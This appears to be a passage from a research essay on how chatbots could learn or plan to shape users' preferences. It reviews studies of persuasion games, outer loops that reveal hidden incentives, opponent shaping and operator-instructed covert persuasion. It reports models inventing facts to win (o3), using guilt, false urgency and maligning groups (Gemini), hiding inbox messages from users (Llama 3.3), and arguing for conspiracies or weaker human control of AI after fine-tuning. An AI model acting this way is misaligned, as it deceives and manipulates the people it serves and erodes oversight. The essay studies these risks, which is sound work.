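A chatbot can act on weaker evidence than a scientist would accept as proof. If it tries each approach ten times and then uses whichever has the higher average, it will choose the better one about 67% of the time. But the approaches differ so little that the better one is hard to identify, and choosing this way improves on a random choice by less than one point of satisfaction per conversation.

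The speed of the reaction also matters. If the user responds to each joke at once, the chatbot can try dozens in an evening and soon learn what makes her laugh. But testing whether she sees less of her friends after a month of conversations gives only one noisy result a month, and her job, health and friendships may all have changed in the meantime. In-context RL therefore works best for the quick, pleasing kind of influence that ordinary training already produces easily.

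A chatbot trying to shape preferences slowly also can't start again with the same person, whereas GPT-4.1 could return to the same four numbers 50 times. A user who has already fallen out with one friend may respond differently when the chatbot criticizes another. If an attempt changes what she wants, the results of earlier attempts become a worse guide to what will work on her next.

A model that already knew a good strategy would need much less evidence. It might only have to find out whether the user was the kind of person the strategy worked on, as the planner could do with Bob in a single step. So a user's reactions may be more useful for choosing among familiar strategies than for discovering a new one.

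An operator could also add results from thousands of other users to the chatbot's context. The chatbot could then have its 780 trials within minutes, but it would no longer be learning only from this user. The operator would also have to decide which results to collect and what counted as success.

### How an outer loop can reveal an incentive

Some experiments with much simpler systems suggest another way that learning over several attempts could lead to influence. Krueger and colleagues tested whether adding an outer loop that selected the most successful learners would make a myopic learner start to act on a long-term incentive.

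Their outer loop was population-based training, in which several learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the software replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still optimizes only its immediate results, but the outer loop can select learners whose earlier actions happened to make good results easier to get later.

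Krueger and colleagues tested this in two tiny environments, which they call unit tests. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. The best immediate prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. For a prediction of $\hat{y}_2$, the second number has an expected squared error of

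$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{y}_2 - y_2)^2] = 1 + \hat{y}_2^2$$

A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current error. If the variance of the first number is greater than 0.25, this prediction reduces the error at the next step by more than that. A learner passes the test if it ignores the later reduction and keeps predicting zero.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action:

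| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The learner is supposed to be myopic, so it passes this test if it defects.

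Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Learners trained with population-based training and a large population often failed. Learners also failed under a different outer loop, which adjusted their weights to maximize their total reward over several steps. The outer loop revealed an incentive previously hidden from the learners, without changing what they themselves optimized.

Some learners failed even without an outer loop. One used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and considered only immediate rewards. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would have had an average reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the learner usually repeated its last action, so it mostly defected after defecting, which earned −0.5, and cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0. This made cooperation look better. In three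 of five runs, the learner went on cooperating 80–90% of the time.

A chatbot could make a similar mistake when it reads its own history. Suppose it has flattered a user for months and she now enjoys flattery more than she used to. She reacts warmly to each new compliment, partly because of the earlier ones. If the chatbot attributes her whole reaction to the latest compliment, it will keep flattering her. It would be acting on a long-term effect of its earlier flattery without having planned ahead or noticed that she had changed.

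Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in its topic, and users were more likely to come back if the top article interested them. The recommender learned to predict users' clicks and got no direct reward for changing its users. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. Compared with an ordinary recommender of the same accuracy, it changed users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

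The simulation can't show how easily real people's interests change, because the researchers built that effect into it. Its only informative result is the difference between the two recommenders.

As a countermeasure, the researchers proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. ("Context" here means the environment, not the text that a language model reads.) If a learner gave up some immediate reward to improve the next step, a rival would then get the benefit. In the unit tests, this usually reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. With ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred as much as 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the recommender simulation.

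Krueger and colleagues' main result shows how developers could accidentally train a system to influence people. It does not show that a finished model would start to do so in use, because the outer loop in population-based training copies and changes weights, which is itself a form of training. A language model's context resembles that outer loop in one respect. Developers may train the model to produce one good reply at a time, but the context accumulates the results of many replies, and a process that operates over the whole history could act on effects that are invisible within one reply.

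Training like Lin and colleagues' is closer to the outer loop, since it rewards a language model for sacrificing one attempt to do better on later ones. If the reward were real users' satisfaction across several sessions, such training might reveal an incentive to change those users. Companies could create a weaker outer loop without changing the weights by testing many sets of instructions for a chatbot and keeping those that lead to the longest conversations. The company, not the model, would then be selecting what goes into the context.

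### Shaping another learner

Research on opponent shaping seems to offer more direct evidence that language models can steer a learner. An opponent shaper chooses its moves partly to influence what the other player learns to do. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a very small language model, in simple repeated games.

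Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary player updated its weights after every episode to improve its own results. The shaper updated its weights only after the whole trial, to maximize its total reward, so its training reflected how the other player had changed during the trial. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary players ended up defecting, and each earned 1 point per round. When a shaper played an ordinary player, the shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10.

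The shaper did not always exploit the other player. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate, ordinary pairs earned an average of 1.30 each, while both players earned about 3.96 when one of them was a shaper.

The researchers describe this as influence "through interaction alone" because the shaper had no direct access to its opponent's weights, but the shaper learned this skill over 200–300 rounds of training. Giving an ordinary player a summary of the episode so far was not enough to make it shape its opponent effectively. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to shape another learner when training rewards it for doing so, but it does not show that an untrained model would work out how to do this.

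Its opponent was also unusual in that it learned by retraining its weights between episodes. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied an opponent that adapted in context, which is a little more like a person adjusting during a conversation. They first trained small neural networks to play the prisoner's dilemma against many different simple strategies. The networks learned to identify what sort of opponent they faced and adapt to it within a single 100-round game.

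The researchers then froze one of these networks and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to exploit the frozen one's readiness to adapt, extorting cooperation from it on unfair terms. This suggests that the ability to adapt can make a player easier to manipulate. When two extorting networks trained against each other, they instead pushed each other toward cooperation.

The frozen network changed its behaviour without any change to its weights, but the network that exploited it learned to do so through weight updates. These results therefore suggest that an in-context learner can be easy to exploit for a player with the right training, but they do not show in-context RL discovering how to shape someone. Neither network was a chat model.

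In both studies, players also change what they do while the rewards of the game stay fixed. The exploited player in the prisoner's dilemma had learned a bad way to get points, but its goal was still to get as many as possible. In DR-MDP terms, the shaper changed the other player's policy, not its reward function $R_\theta$. A chatbot that used the same technique on a user might get her to give in more often without changing what she wants.

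## Planning influence in a chain of thought

Learning from a user's reactions is slow, because a chatbot has to send each message to find out how the user responds. Planning could be much faster, since a reasoning model can use its chain of thought to list possible messages, guess how the user would reply to each, and compare the likely outcomes.

### Searching over messages

Moore and colleagues give the example of persuading someone to become vegan. It helps to know whether she cares about animal welfare, worries about the environment or cooks a lot. A planner would first find this out by asking or from what she has already said. It would then predict how each possible message would change her beliefs and values, choose the sequence with the best predicted result, and send the first message. After her reply, it would update its picture of her and replan the remaining messages.

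This procedure is a search over sequences of messages. Let $b$ be the planner's estimate of the user's cognitive state, $m$ a message and $o$ her reply. With $h$ messages left, the best expected total is

$$V_h(b) = \max_m \left[ r(b, m) + \sum_o P(o \mid b, m)\, V_{h-1}(b_{m,o}) \right]$$

Here $r(b, m)$ is the expected immediate reward and $P(o \mid b, m)$ is the predicted probability of each reply. The revised estimate $b_{m,o}$ accounts for what her reply reveals and how the message has changed her. Bob's planner used a simpler version of this calculation because it had access to his current state and a table of his reactions.

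A model trying to persuade a user can benefit from asking a question that doesn't itself persuade, because the answer helps the model choose what to say next. Suppose one argument for veganism works only on people who care about animals, another works only on people who care about the climate, and the user is equally likely to be either kind of person. If the wrong argument would end the discussion, a model that guesses succeeds half the time, while one that asks first always succeeds. Asking first has no advantage if a wrong argument does no harm, because the model can try both.

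The number of possible conversations grows quickly with their length. If the model chooses among five messages at each turn and the user can give three kinds of reply, there are 3,375 possible conversations of three turns and about 760,000 of five. A chain of thought can cover only a few of them, so the model has to be good at guessing which ones are worth considering.

### How errors grow from turn to turn

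The search also depends on an accurate model of the person. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use several mathematical models of how people respond to evidence. In one of them, named after the economist David Grether, a person's odds on a claim after seeing some evidence are

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}$$

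The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. A person with $\beta$ below 1 reacts too weakly to evidence.

Suppose a user thinks a claim is 10% likely, and each of the planner's messages contains independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The planner models her as following Bayes' rule, but her $\beta$ is 0.5.

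| Messages sent | Belief the planner predicts | Her actual belief | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 31% | 18% | 13 |
| 2 | 64% | 31% | 33 |
| 3 | 88% | 47% | 41 |

The error in the odds the planner predicts for the user doubles with every message. If its goal were to make her at least 80% sure of the claim, it would stop after three messages, when she still thought the claim more likely false than true.

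Revising the plan can stop this. If she honestly reports after the first message that she is now 18% sure, the planner can infer her $\beta$ and calculate that it needs six messages instead of three. But if she says "good point" to be polite, the planner may not detect the error. A change in her values might not show in her replies for weeks, so a plan to shape her preferences slowly could run uncorrected for much longer than a plan to win an argument.

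Searching through more plans doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse, because the planner tends to choose whichever plan it overestimates most. Suppose all the plans would work equally well, but the planner's predictions of their effects have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best-looking of five plans will seem 3.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of a thousand will seem almost 10 points better.

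### A game that requires planning

MindGames is the game in which o3 tried to persuade first a program and then people. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, with only the programmed target.

The game has three policy proposals, and each may raise, lower or leave unchanged three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. Learning two of the missing facts would lead the target to prefer the persuader's proposal, while learning the other two would lead it to prefer a third proposal.

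In one game, the persuader is promoting proposal A, the target starts out preferring C, and the target likes safety, speed and trust. The following scores fit that game, with one point for each effect the target likes and minus one for its opposite:

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
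| Also, C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also, B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the second row, A and C are tied, and the programmed target keeps its original choice. The persuader therefore has to reveal two facts about two different proposals and then stop, because the target can't unlearn anything extra it is told.

Only facts can persuade the programmed target, which the researchers call the rational bot, and it volunteers no information. A badly chosen fact can lose the game, so it usually helps to ask the target questions before revealing anything.

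In the revealed version of the experiment, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the hidden version, it had to ask about these things, keep track of the answers and decide when it had enough information to act. Comparing the two versions shows whether a persuader has trouble obtaining information or using it.

Luck rarely wins this game. If a persuader reveals $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating itself, its chance of winning is

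$$P_{\text{win}} = \frac{7^n - 2 \cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

There are $9^n$ equally likely sequences of facts, and $7^n$ of them avoid both harmful ones. The other two terms in the numerator remove the sequences that leave out a useful fact. The result peaks at about 7.5%, with six facts.

### Results against the bot

For comparison with the models, 124 people also tried to persuade the bot. Each persuader in the table played about 200 games in each version.

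| Persuader | Revealed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | 10–18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 70% | similar to o1-preview |
| GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models | 20% or less | similar to o1-preview |
| o3, from the 2026 study | 65% | 6% |

The figure for o1-preview is a range because the published figures are inconsistent, but its hidden result was not significantly better than the 10% the researchers allowed for chance. The human average was 29%, but some people never won and others won every game.

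The three reasoning models (o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and o3) did much better than people when they were told the target's beliefs and values. The other models did not, although some were large. This suggests that a chain of thought helps a model work out which facts to reveal.

In the hidden version, people asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games. No model did so in more than 23%. On average, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, while the models did no better with eight messages than with one.

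o3 had the same difficulty, although it did ask questions. It made 4.7 requests for information per game, compared with 6.1 for people, but revealed 5.3 facts to their 2.5. By the formula for random disclosure, revealing five facts blindly would win 7.4% of games, so o3's 6% is about what one would expect if its questions had not helped at all.

One published conversation shows how this could happen. o3 spent its first three messages praising a proposal because it would speed up development and raise public trust. In the fourth, it checked whether the target, a bot, liked those effects, and the bot disliked both. o3 then claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was more than three times as large as its other effects, a figure that was not part of the game. The bot ignored the claim and o3 lost.

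### Results with people

The human persuaders earned a dollar for each success when the targets were people. The table compares how they and o3 did against people with how they did against the bot.

| Target | Version | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
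| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

o3 did better than human persuaders in all four comparisons with human targets, but its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed versions. The 94% comes from just 18 games, and after correction for multiple tests that lead narrowly missed the usual threshold.

The researchers had discarded games in which the target's first choice did not fit their assigned or estimated values. This removed about half of o3's games in the second experiment and three quarters in the third. When they kept these games, o3 still led in the revealed versions of both experiments. In the third experiment, its lead also became significant in the hidden version, but o3 no longer did significantly better with revealed information than without it. The evidence that o3 was more persuasive than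 these human persuaders is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made good use of what it knew about each target.

o3 also didn't behave like a planner. When people played with assigned values, it made 0.4 requests for information per game in the hidden version, where it needed the answers, and 2.2 in the revealed version, where it already had them.

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion doesn't require planning theory of mind. They suggest that people use a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to choices when they have to, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive tactics. They acknowledge that o3's failure with the bot could have other explanations, such as limited working memory or difficulty with an unusually unhelpful conversation partner.

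The researchers think o3 may have succeeded with people partly by flooding them with information. This would fit the contests with expert persuaders, where making more factual claims was associated with greater success. But their statistical checks don't clearly support the explanation. In the experiment with assigned values, revealing more of the game's facts wasn't clearly associated with success, and longer messages were associated with less success. But o3's messages were nearly three times as long as people's, so the analysis may not be able to separate the effect of length from the effect of the persuader being o3.

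That count of facts also leaves out the claims o3 made up. In published conversations, it told one person that a wider choice of school meals would cause 15–20% food waste, and another that part of an energy project's revenue would restore kelp and coral. The game contained no such information, and both people later chose o3's proposal. A model can invent convincing details about a policy without a plan and with very little knowledge of the listener.

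People did not generally make choices that were worse for them by their assigned values, which looks more like cooperation than manipulation. In 61% of games, human targets chose the same proposal the bot would have chosen given what the persuader had revealed. They chose an equally good one in 20% of games and a better one in 19%.

### Whether the models could plan with help

The human persuaders also largely stopped planning when talking to people. They asked 6.1 questions per game in the hidden version with the bot, but only 1.6 when talking to people with assigned values and 1.3 when talking to people with real ones. In the second experiment, what they revealed to people in the hidden version would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games, although human persuaders facing the bot won 29%. A persuader that doesn't plan in ordinary conversation may still be able to plan. The evidence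 that o3 could not plan comes from its games with the bot.

A model might also fail with the bot only because it hasn't realized it should ask questions. Moore and colleagues tested several kinds of help in the hidden version. A hint that questions might be useful did not improve success. Showing o1-preview a complete example of a well-played game raised its success rate from 20% to 60%. Making it choose explicitly on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact raised the rate to 80%, about as high as in the revealed version.

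Each kind of help was tested in only 20 games, so the true rate behind that 80% could be from about 56% to 94%. Still, the improvement suggests that o1-preview could use the answers once prompted to get them. DeepSeek-R1 improved only when it had to choose between asking and revealing. The other models asked more questions with help, in some cases in every game, but didn't win more often.

Deciding to ask is part of planning, so the models' failure still counts. But these results suggest it may matter less for a chatbot that has instructions to get to know its users, or persistent memory that already holds the answers.

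Another possible explanation is that o3 couldn't retain its plans between turns. The researchers gave it only the messages of the current conversation, so it apparently could not reread its earlier reasoning. If it planned to ask two questions and then reveal two facts, it would have to work out that plan again at every turn. Software that kept the reasoning in the context would remove this handicap.

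These results are also old. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and o3 did no better in the hidden game. Two models seven months apart are weak evidence of a lasting limit, given how much reasoning models have improved since. A few hundred automated games against the bot would show whether a current model has the same weakness. If it won most of the hidden games without help, we could infer little from o3's results about the chatbots people now use.

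Even then, success would only show that the model could plan to change the bot's choice over eight messages. The bot's values never change, and each fact has a known effect on its scores. A plan to change what a real person values would need a theory of how one value replaces another. o3 tried something like this with a human target, arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems, but the study didn't measure whether such arguments changed what anyone cared about.

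### Whether thinking makes a model more persuasive

The gap between reasoning models and other models in MindGames could come from differences other than their thinking. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by switching thinking on and off in the same models. Each model tried to talk another model out of a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, or to change its stance on a debatable claim.

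Having the persuader think first but send only its final argument lowered its success rate on factual questions by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, but raised it by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. The researchers suspect that thinking sometimes introduced contradictions into the argument. This seems plausible, because thinking carefully about a wrong answer is likely to reveal that it is wrong.

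Sending the thinking along with the argument raised success by about 21 points on average. To find out why, the researchers replaced the thinking with other text:

| What accompanied the argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
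| Another model's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

Most of the benefit evidently came from length and repetition. The content of the thinking still mattered, since an argument was less persuasive with thinking that did not match it than with none.

Thinking was more useful to the model being persuaded than to the persuader. When the model being persuaded used thinking, the persuader's success on factual questions fell by an average of 3.4 points if the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points if it also sent its own thinking. A model that works through a question again is more likely to keep an answer that was already correct.

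Zhao and colleagues describe these results as a duality in which reasoning makes models both more persuasive and harder to persuade. The gain in persuasiveness depends on the target seeing the reasoning. The relevant figures for a chatbot that planned its influence privately range from −8.7 to +1.7, and they don't suggest that reasoning helps much.

These figures come from models persuading models, mostly with a single message, and random text would hardly convince a person. A persuader who sends only one message also has nothing to plan except its wording. In the revealed version of MindGames, where success depended on working out the right combination of facts, reasoning models had a large advantage. Thinking may therefore help a persuader most when the problem has several interacting parts and the model already has the information to solve it.

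### Choosing what to disclose

Economists study this kind of problem as Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender influences a receiver by deciding in advance what information the receiver will get. The receiver knows how the sender decides this, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then takes the action it expects to best satisfy its own preferences.

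Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a court convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor who provides no evidence gets no convictions, and one who reveals the truth about everyone gets 30. But the prosecutor could commission an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 defendants are guilty, so the court convicts them all. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as by revealing the truth, without lying and even though the court knows how the investigation works.

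In both this example and MindGames, partial disclosure is better for the persuader than revealing everything or nothing. The theory also keeps preferences fixed. The court wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent throughout, and the prosecutor changes only the court's beliefs.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used this theory to build persuasion games from human debates on controversial topics. One model argued for a claim, and another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave its stance on a seven-point scale before and after the argument. Cheng and You also trained a small model by reinforcement learning to persuade better.

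| Persuader | Trained in these games? | Change after one round | Change after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Training nearly doubled the small model's effect over three rounds, but large models without this training did considerably better. The results without training are the relevant ones for the argument that models can work out how to influence others while in use. They suggest that general ability can make up for a lack of practice at persuasion, at least when the listener is another model.

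DeepSeek-R1's effect over three rounds was more than five times its effect in one, and Cheng and You also found that larger models varied their messages more as the conversation went on. This could mean that the models were adapting to the listener, but a model that moved on to its next-best argument each round would produce the same pattern. The persuaders relied mostly on evidence, credibility and the consequences of the claim, and the study didn't test whether they would change tactics for a different listener.

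The scores depended very heavily on which model was the listener. The untrained small model moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.21 points over three rounds but moved Mistral-7B by 1.34, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. In a check with 45 people, the listener's changes of mind looked broadly reasonable, but those people only read the conversations and nobody tried to persuade them. The scores are therefore better for comparing persuaders with the same listener than for predicting how far a person would move.

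### Simulating the user

Some or all of the search can happen outside a model's chain of thought. A developer could write a program in which one language model proposes messages, a second simulates the user and a third scores the simulated conversations. If the program considers five messages at each turn and simulates one reply to each, looking three turns ahead takes 155 messages and 155 replies. That is practical, so the accuracy of the simulated user would probably be a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation.

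Cheng and colleagues measured this accuracy in a courtroom setting. They split historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence and asked language models to play the court. In some tests, they told the models to weigh the evidence using a particular formula, such as Grether's. Large models, including GPT-5, could shift their verdicts in the direction the formula required, but small ones did so unreliably. The order of the evidence influenced all the models, even when the researchers told them to follow Bayes' rule, under which order should make no difference.

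For small models, the researchers also compared the stated probability of guilt with the formula's correct result. With parameter values outside the training range, Llama-3.1-8B was off by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen-2.5-7B by 0.27. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate simulation reduced these errors to about 0.17. A planner relying on such a simulator would still often misjudge a listener after one piece of evidence, and its error could grow with each new piece.

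Errors made without such training may also be systematic. Earlier research that Cheng and colleagues cite found that language models tend to overestimate how rational people are. A planner with that bias would make the same mistake as the planner that assumed a user followed Bayes' rule when she was actually slow to change her mind.

Small models trained to persuade simulated listeners that weighed evidence in different ways changed beliefs 2.5–12% more than models trained only on Bayesian listeners, and the benefit carried over to GPT-5-mini. This shows that a persuader can benefit from practice with imperfect simulations. But these models learned through changes to their weights, so the result doesn't show that a model could find the same strategies by simulating listeners while in use.

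The researchers also tried to simulate particular decision-makers. For each of 446 court sessions, they used the recorded verdicts to estimate how the judge weighed evidence, then gave this estimate to a language model. With stronger models, the simulated verdicts matched the real ones roughly 5–9% more often than when the model received a persona description instead.

The sessions averaged 127 cases each, and every case ended in a clear verdict. A chatbot's history with one user may be longer but will contain few decisions this clear. The method also assumes that the judge weighed evidence the same way throughout a session. A plan to shape someone's preferences is meant to change how she decides, so the better it worked, the sooner a simulation based on her past choices would be out of date.

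## Where an aim to shape preferences could come from

The planner that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist was given its objective as part of the example. A deployed chatbot would need another source for its objective, which could be the operator (the company that builds a product on the model), a task that goes better if the user's preferences change, training, or the conversation itself.

I'll say a model has an aim if it chooses what to write based on whether it will bring about some result, and would write something else if that text stopped working. A model can also influence people without an aim. If its training text favours one side of an argument, its answers may move readers toward that side even though the model doesn't choose them for that effect. I'll call this a lean.

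### An operator's instruction

The simplest source of an aim is a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's first message. If an operator writes "get the user to prefer our premium plan", the model only has to represent that result and a way to reach it.

Akbulut and colleagues tested how Google's Gemini 3 Pro acts on such an instruction, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, whose hidden goal was to persuade them to favour one side.

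Under "explicit steering", the prompt also listed particular manipulative tactics for Gemini to use. Under "non-explicit steering", the prompt included the goal but not the tactics, along with an instruction not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Participants then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it, one of which involved giving up or risking some of their bonus.

These percentages are calculated from the study's counts. A view counts as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the cards or the model favoured.

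| Domain and outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
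| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini was most effective in finance. In health, under non-explicit steering, it strengthened people's views less often than the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, and participants found Gemini repetitive on this subject. The differences in donations, requests for an adviser on finance or health, and payments for supplements were not statistically significant.

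Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, for example, Indian participants were more willing to commit money, but their views strengthened less often.

The researchers counted eight kinds of manipulative cue in the policy conversations, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but none of the four outcomes in these conversations differed significantly between the two conditions.

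People were less likely to be persuaded when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded when it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting. The counts of these cues also came from a language model that was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

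The study provides little evidence about where an aim comes from, because Gemini had a covert goal under both kinds of steering. It tests which methods a model chooses once it has an aim. The best evidence on the aim itself is in an appendix, where Gemini talked to simulated participants about policy. When instructed to help the participant reach a decision, Gemini used a manipulative cue in 1.9% of its replies. This rose to 22.3% when it had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and to 64.5% when it had both.

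Gemini manipulated simulated participants more than real ones, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. But the comparison suggests that most of Gemini's manipulation under non-explicit steering came from having the goal. It doesn't rule out subtler steering, since a model can favour one side without using any of the eight cues.

An operator who aims to shape users' preferences may not have to state that aim, because the model may only need to follow a style. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) examined seemingly neutral chatbots that framed US budget choices in terms of a value such as fiscal conservatism. It concluded that subtle framing can shape civic judgments without misinformation or open partisanship.

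### A task that goes better if the user changes

An AI model coaching a client who hates running could remind her to train every morning, or it could help her come to enjoy running, which would probably work for longer. The model could find the second strategy without being told to change her preferences, but it would have to represent what counts as success at the task and infer that her dislike of running is an obstacle. She may be grateful for the change if she sought coaching to make herself want to run.

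An aim to shape preferences could also come from selling. A seller with a good product can look for customers who already want something like it, but if the product is bad, the seller has to mislead people or change what they want. The temptation to do either should therefore depend on the product as well as the seller's character.

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in 13,590 runs across six environments. They varied the framing, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it; the incentive, from none to high; and the difficulty, meaning how much the model needed manipulation to succeed.

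| Environment | What the researchers measured | Strongest driver |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating one's own valuation | Incentive |
| Village commons | Holding back from a shared pool | Framing |
| Inbox triage | Hiding messages on a topic from the user | Framing |
| Debate | Moving a jury toward a false claim | Difficulty |
| Sales | Misleading or false answers to a buyer | Difficulty |
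| Committee | Overrating a favoured candidate | Difficulty |

Difficulty mattered most where models could gain by distorting facts, while framing or incentives mattered most where they could gain by misrepresenting or taking an action. The researchers found this pattern in five environments and correctly predicted that inbox triage would fit it. With so few environments, though, the overall difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.106).

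The models showed no sign of a general trait of manipulativeness. Ranking them by how much they manipulated in each of the first five environments gave rankings with an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in sales.

I think this is weaker evidence than it looks. With only six models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so any single pair of environments provides little evidence. The measures also have little in common. The village commons measures free-riding, and the committee measure is a private rating the model gives before it has spoken to anyone. A model with a steady inclination to change people's minds might not stand out on either.

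Some models did behave differently from the others. In inbox triage, the system prompt told the model that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, counted against its performance. Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost none of these messages from the user, even when it had permission to. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, hid about a fifth of them when told that the topic should never affect how it handled a message, and 72% when it had permission to hide them.

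Zaman and colleagues also argue that just stating an incentive does nothing. Models responded to a penalty that reduced their score in bargaining, but hardly responded on average when a prompt only restated their goal. If so, an operator who writes "you are graded on user retention" may not give the model much of an aim. But the response varied by model. In inbox triage, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded to the stated incentive about as strongly as to the framing, while the other four models responded weakly or not at all.

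None of these experiments let a model change what someone wanted. The buyer in the sales task was a script that asked five factual questions. The results show how a task can push a model toward dishonesty. A difficult sale seems likely to push a model toward preference shaping in the same way, but nobody has tested this with a seller that could choose between finding a customer who already wants the product and persuading someone else to want it.

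### What training may leave behind

Training on user feedback can teach a model to seek approval, as it did with the therapy chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained. Seeking approval by itself only gives the model a reason to please the user in its next reply. For approval to give it a reason to change her preferences, the model would also have to represent her future approval, recognize that it depends on what she comes to want, and give that future approval enough weight to affect what it writes now.

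Training might more easily instil a habit of persuading. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) paired a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with simulated users who disagreed with various claims. The model's instructions didn't mention persuasion, and they recorded how often it argued for the claims anyway. They then fine-tuned it on truthful arguments about harmless topics and tested it again.

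| Type of claim | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial claims | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
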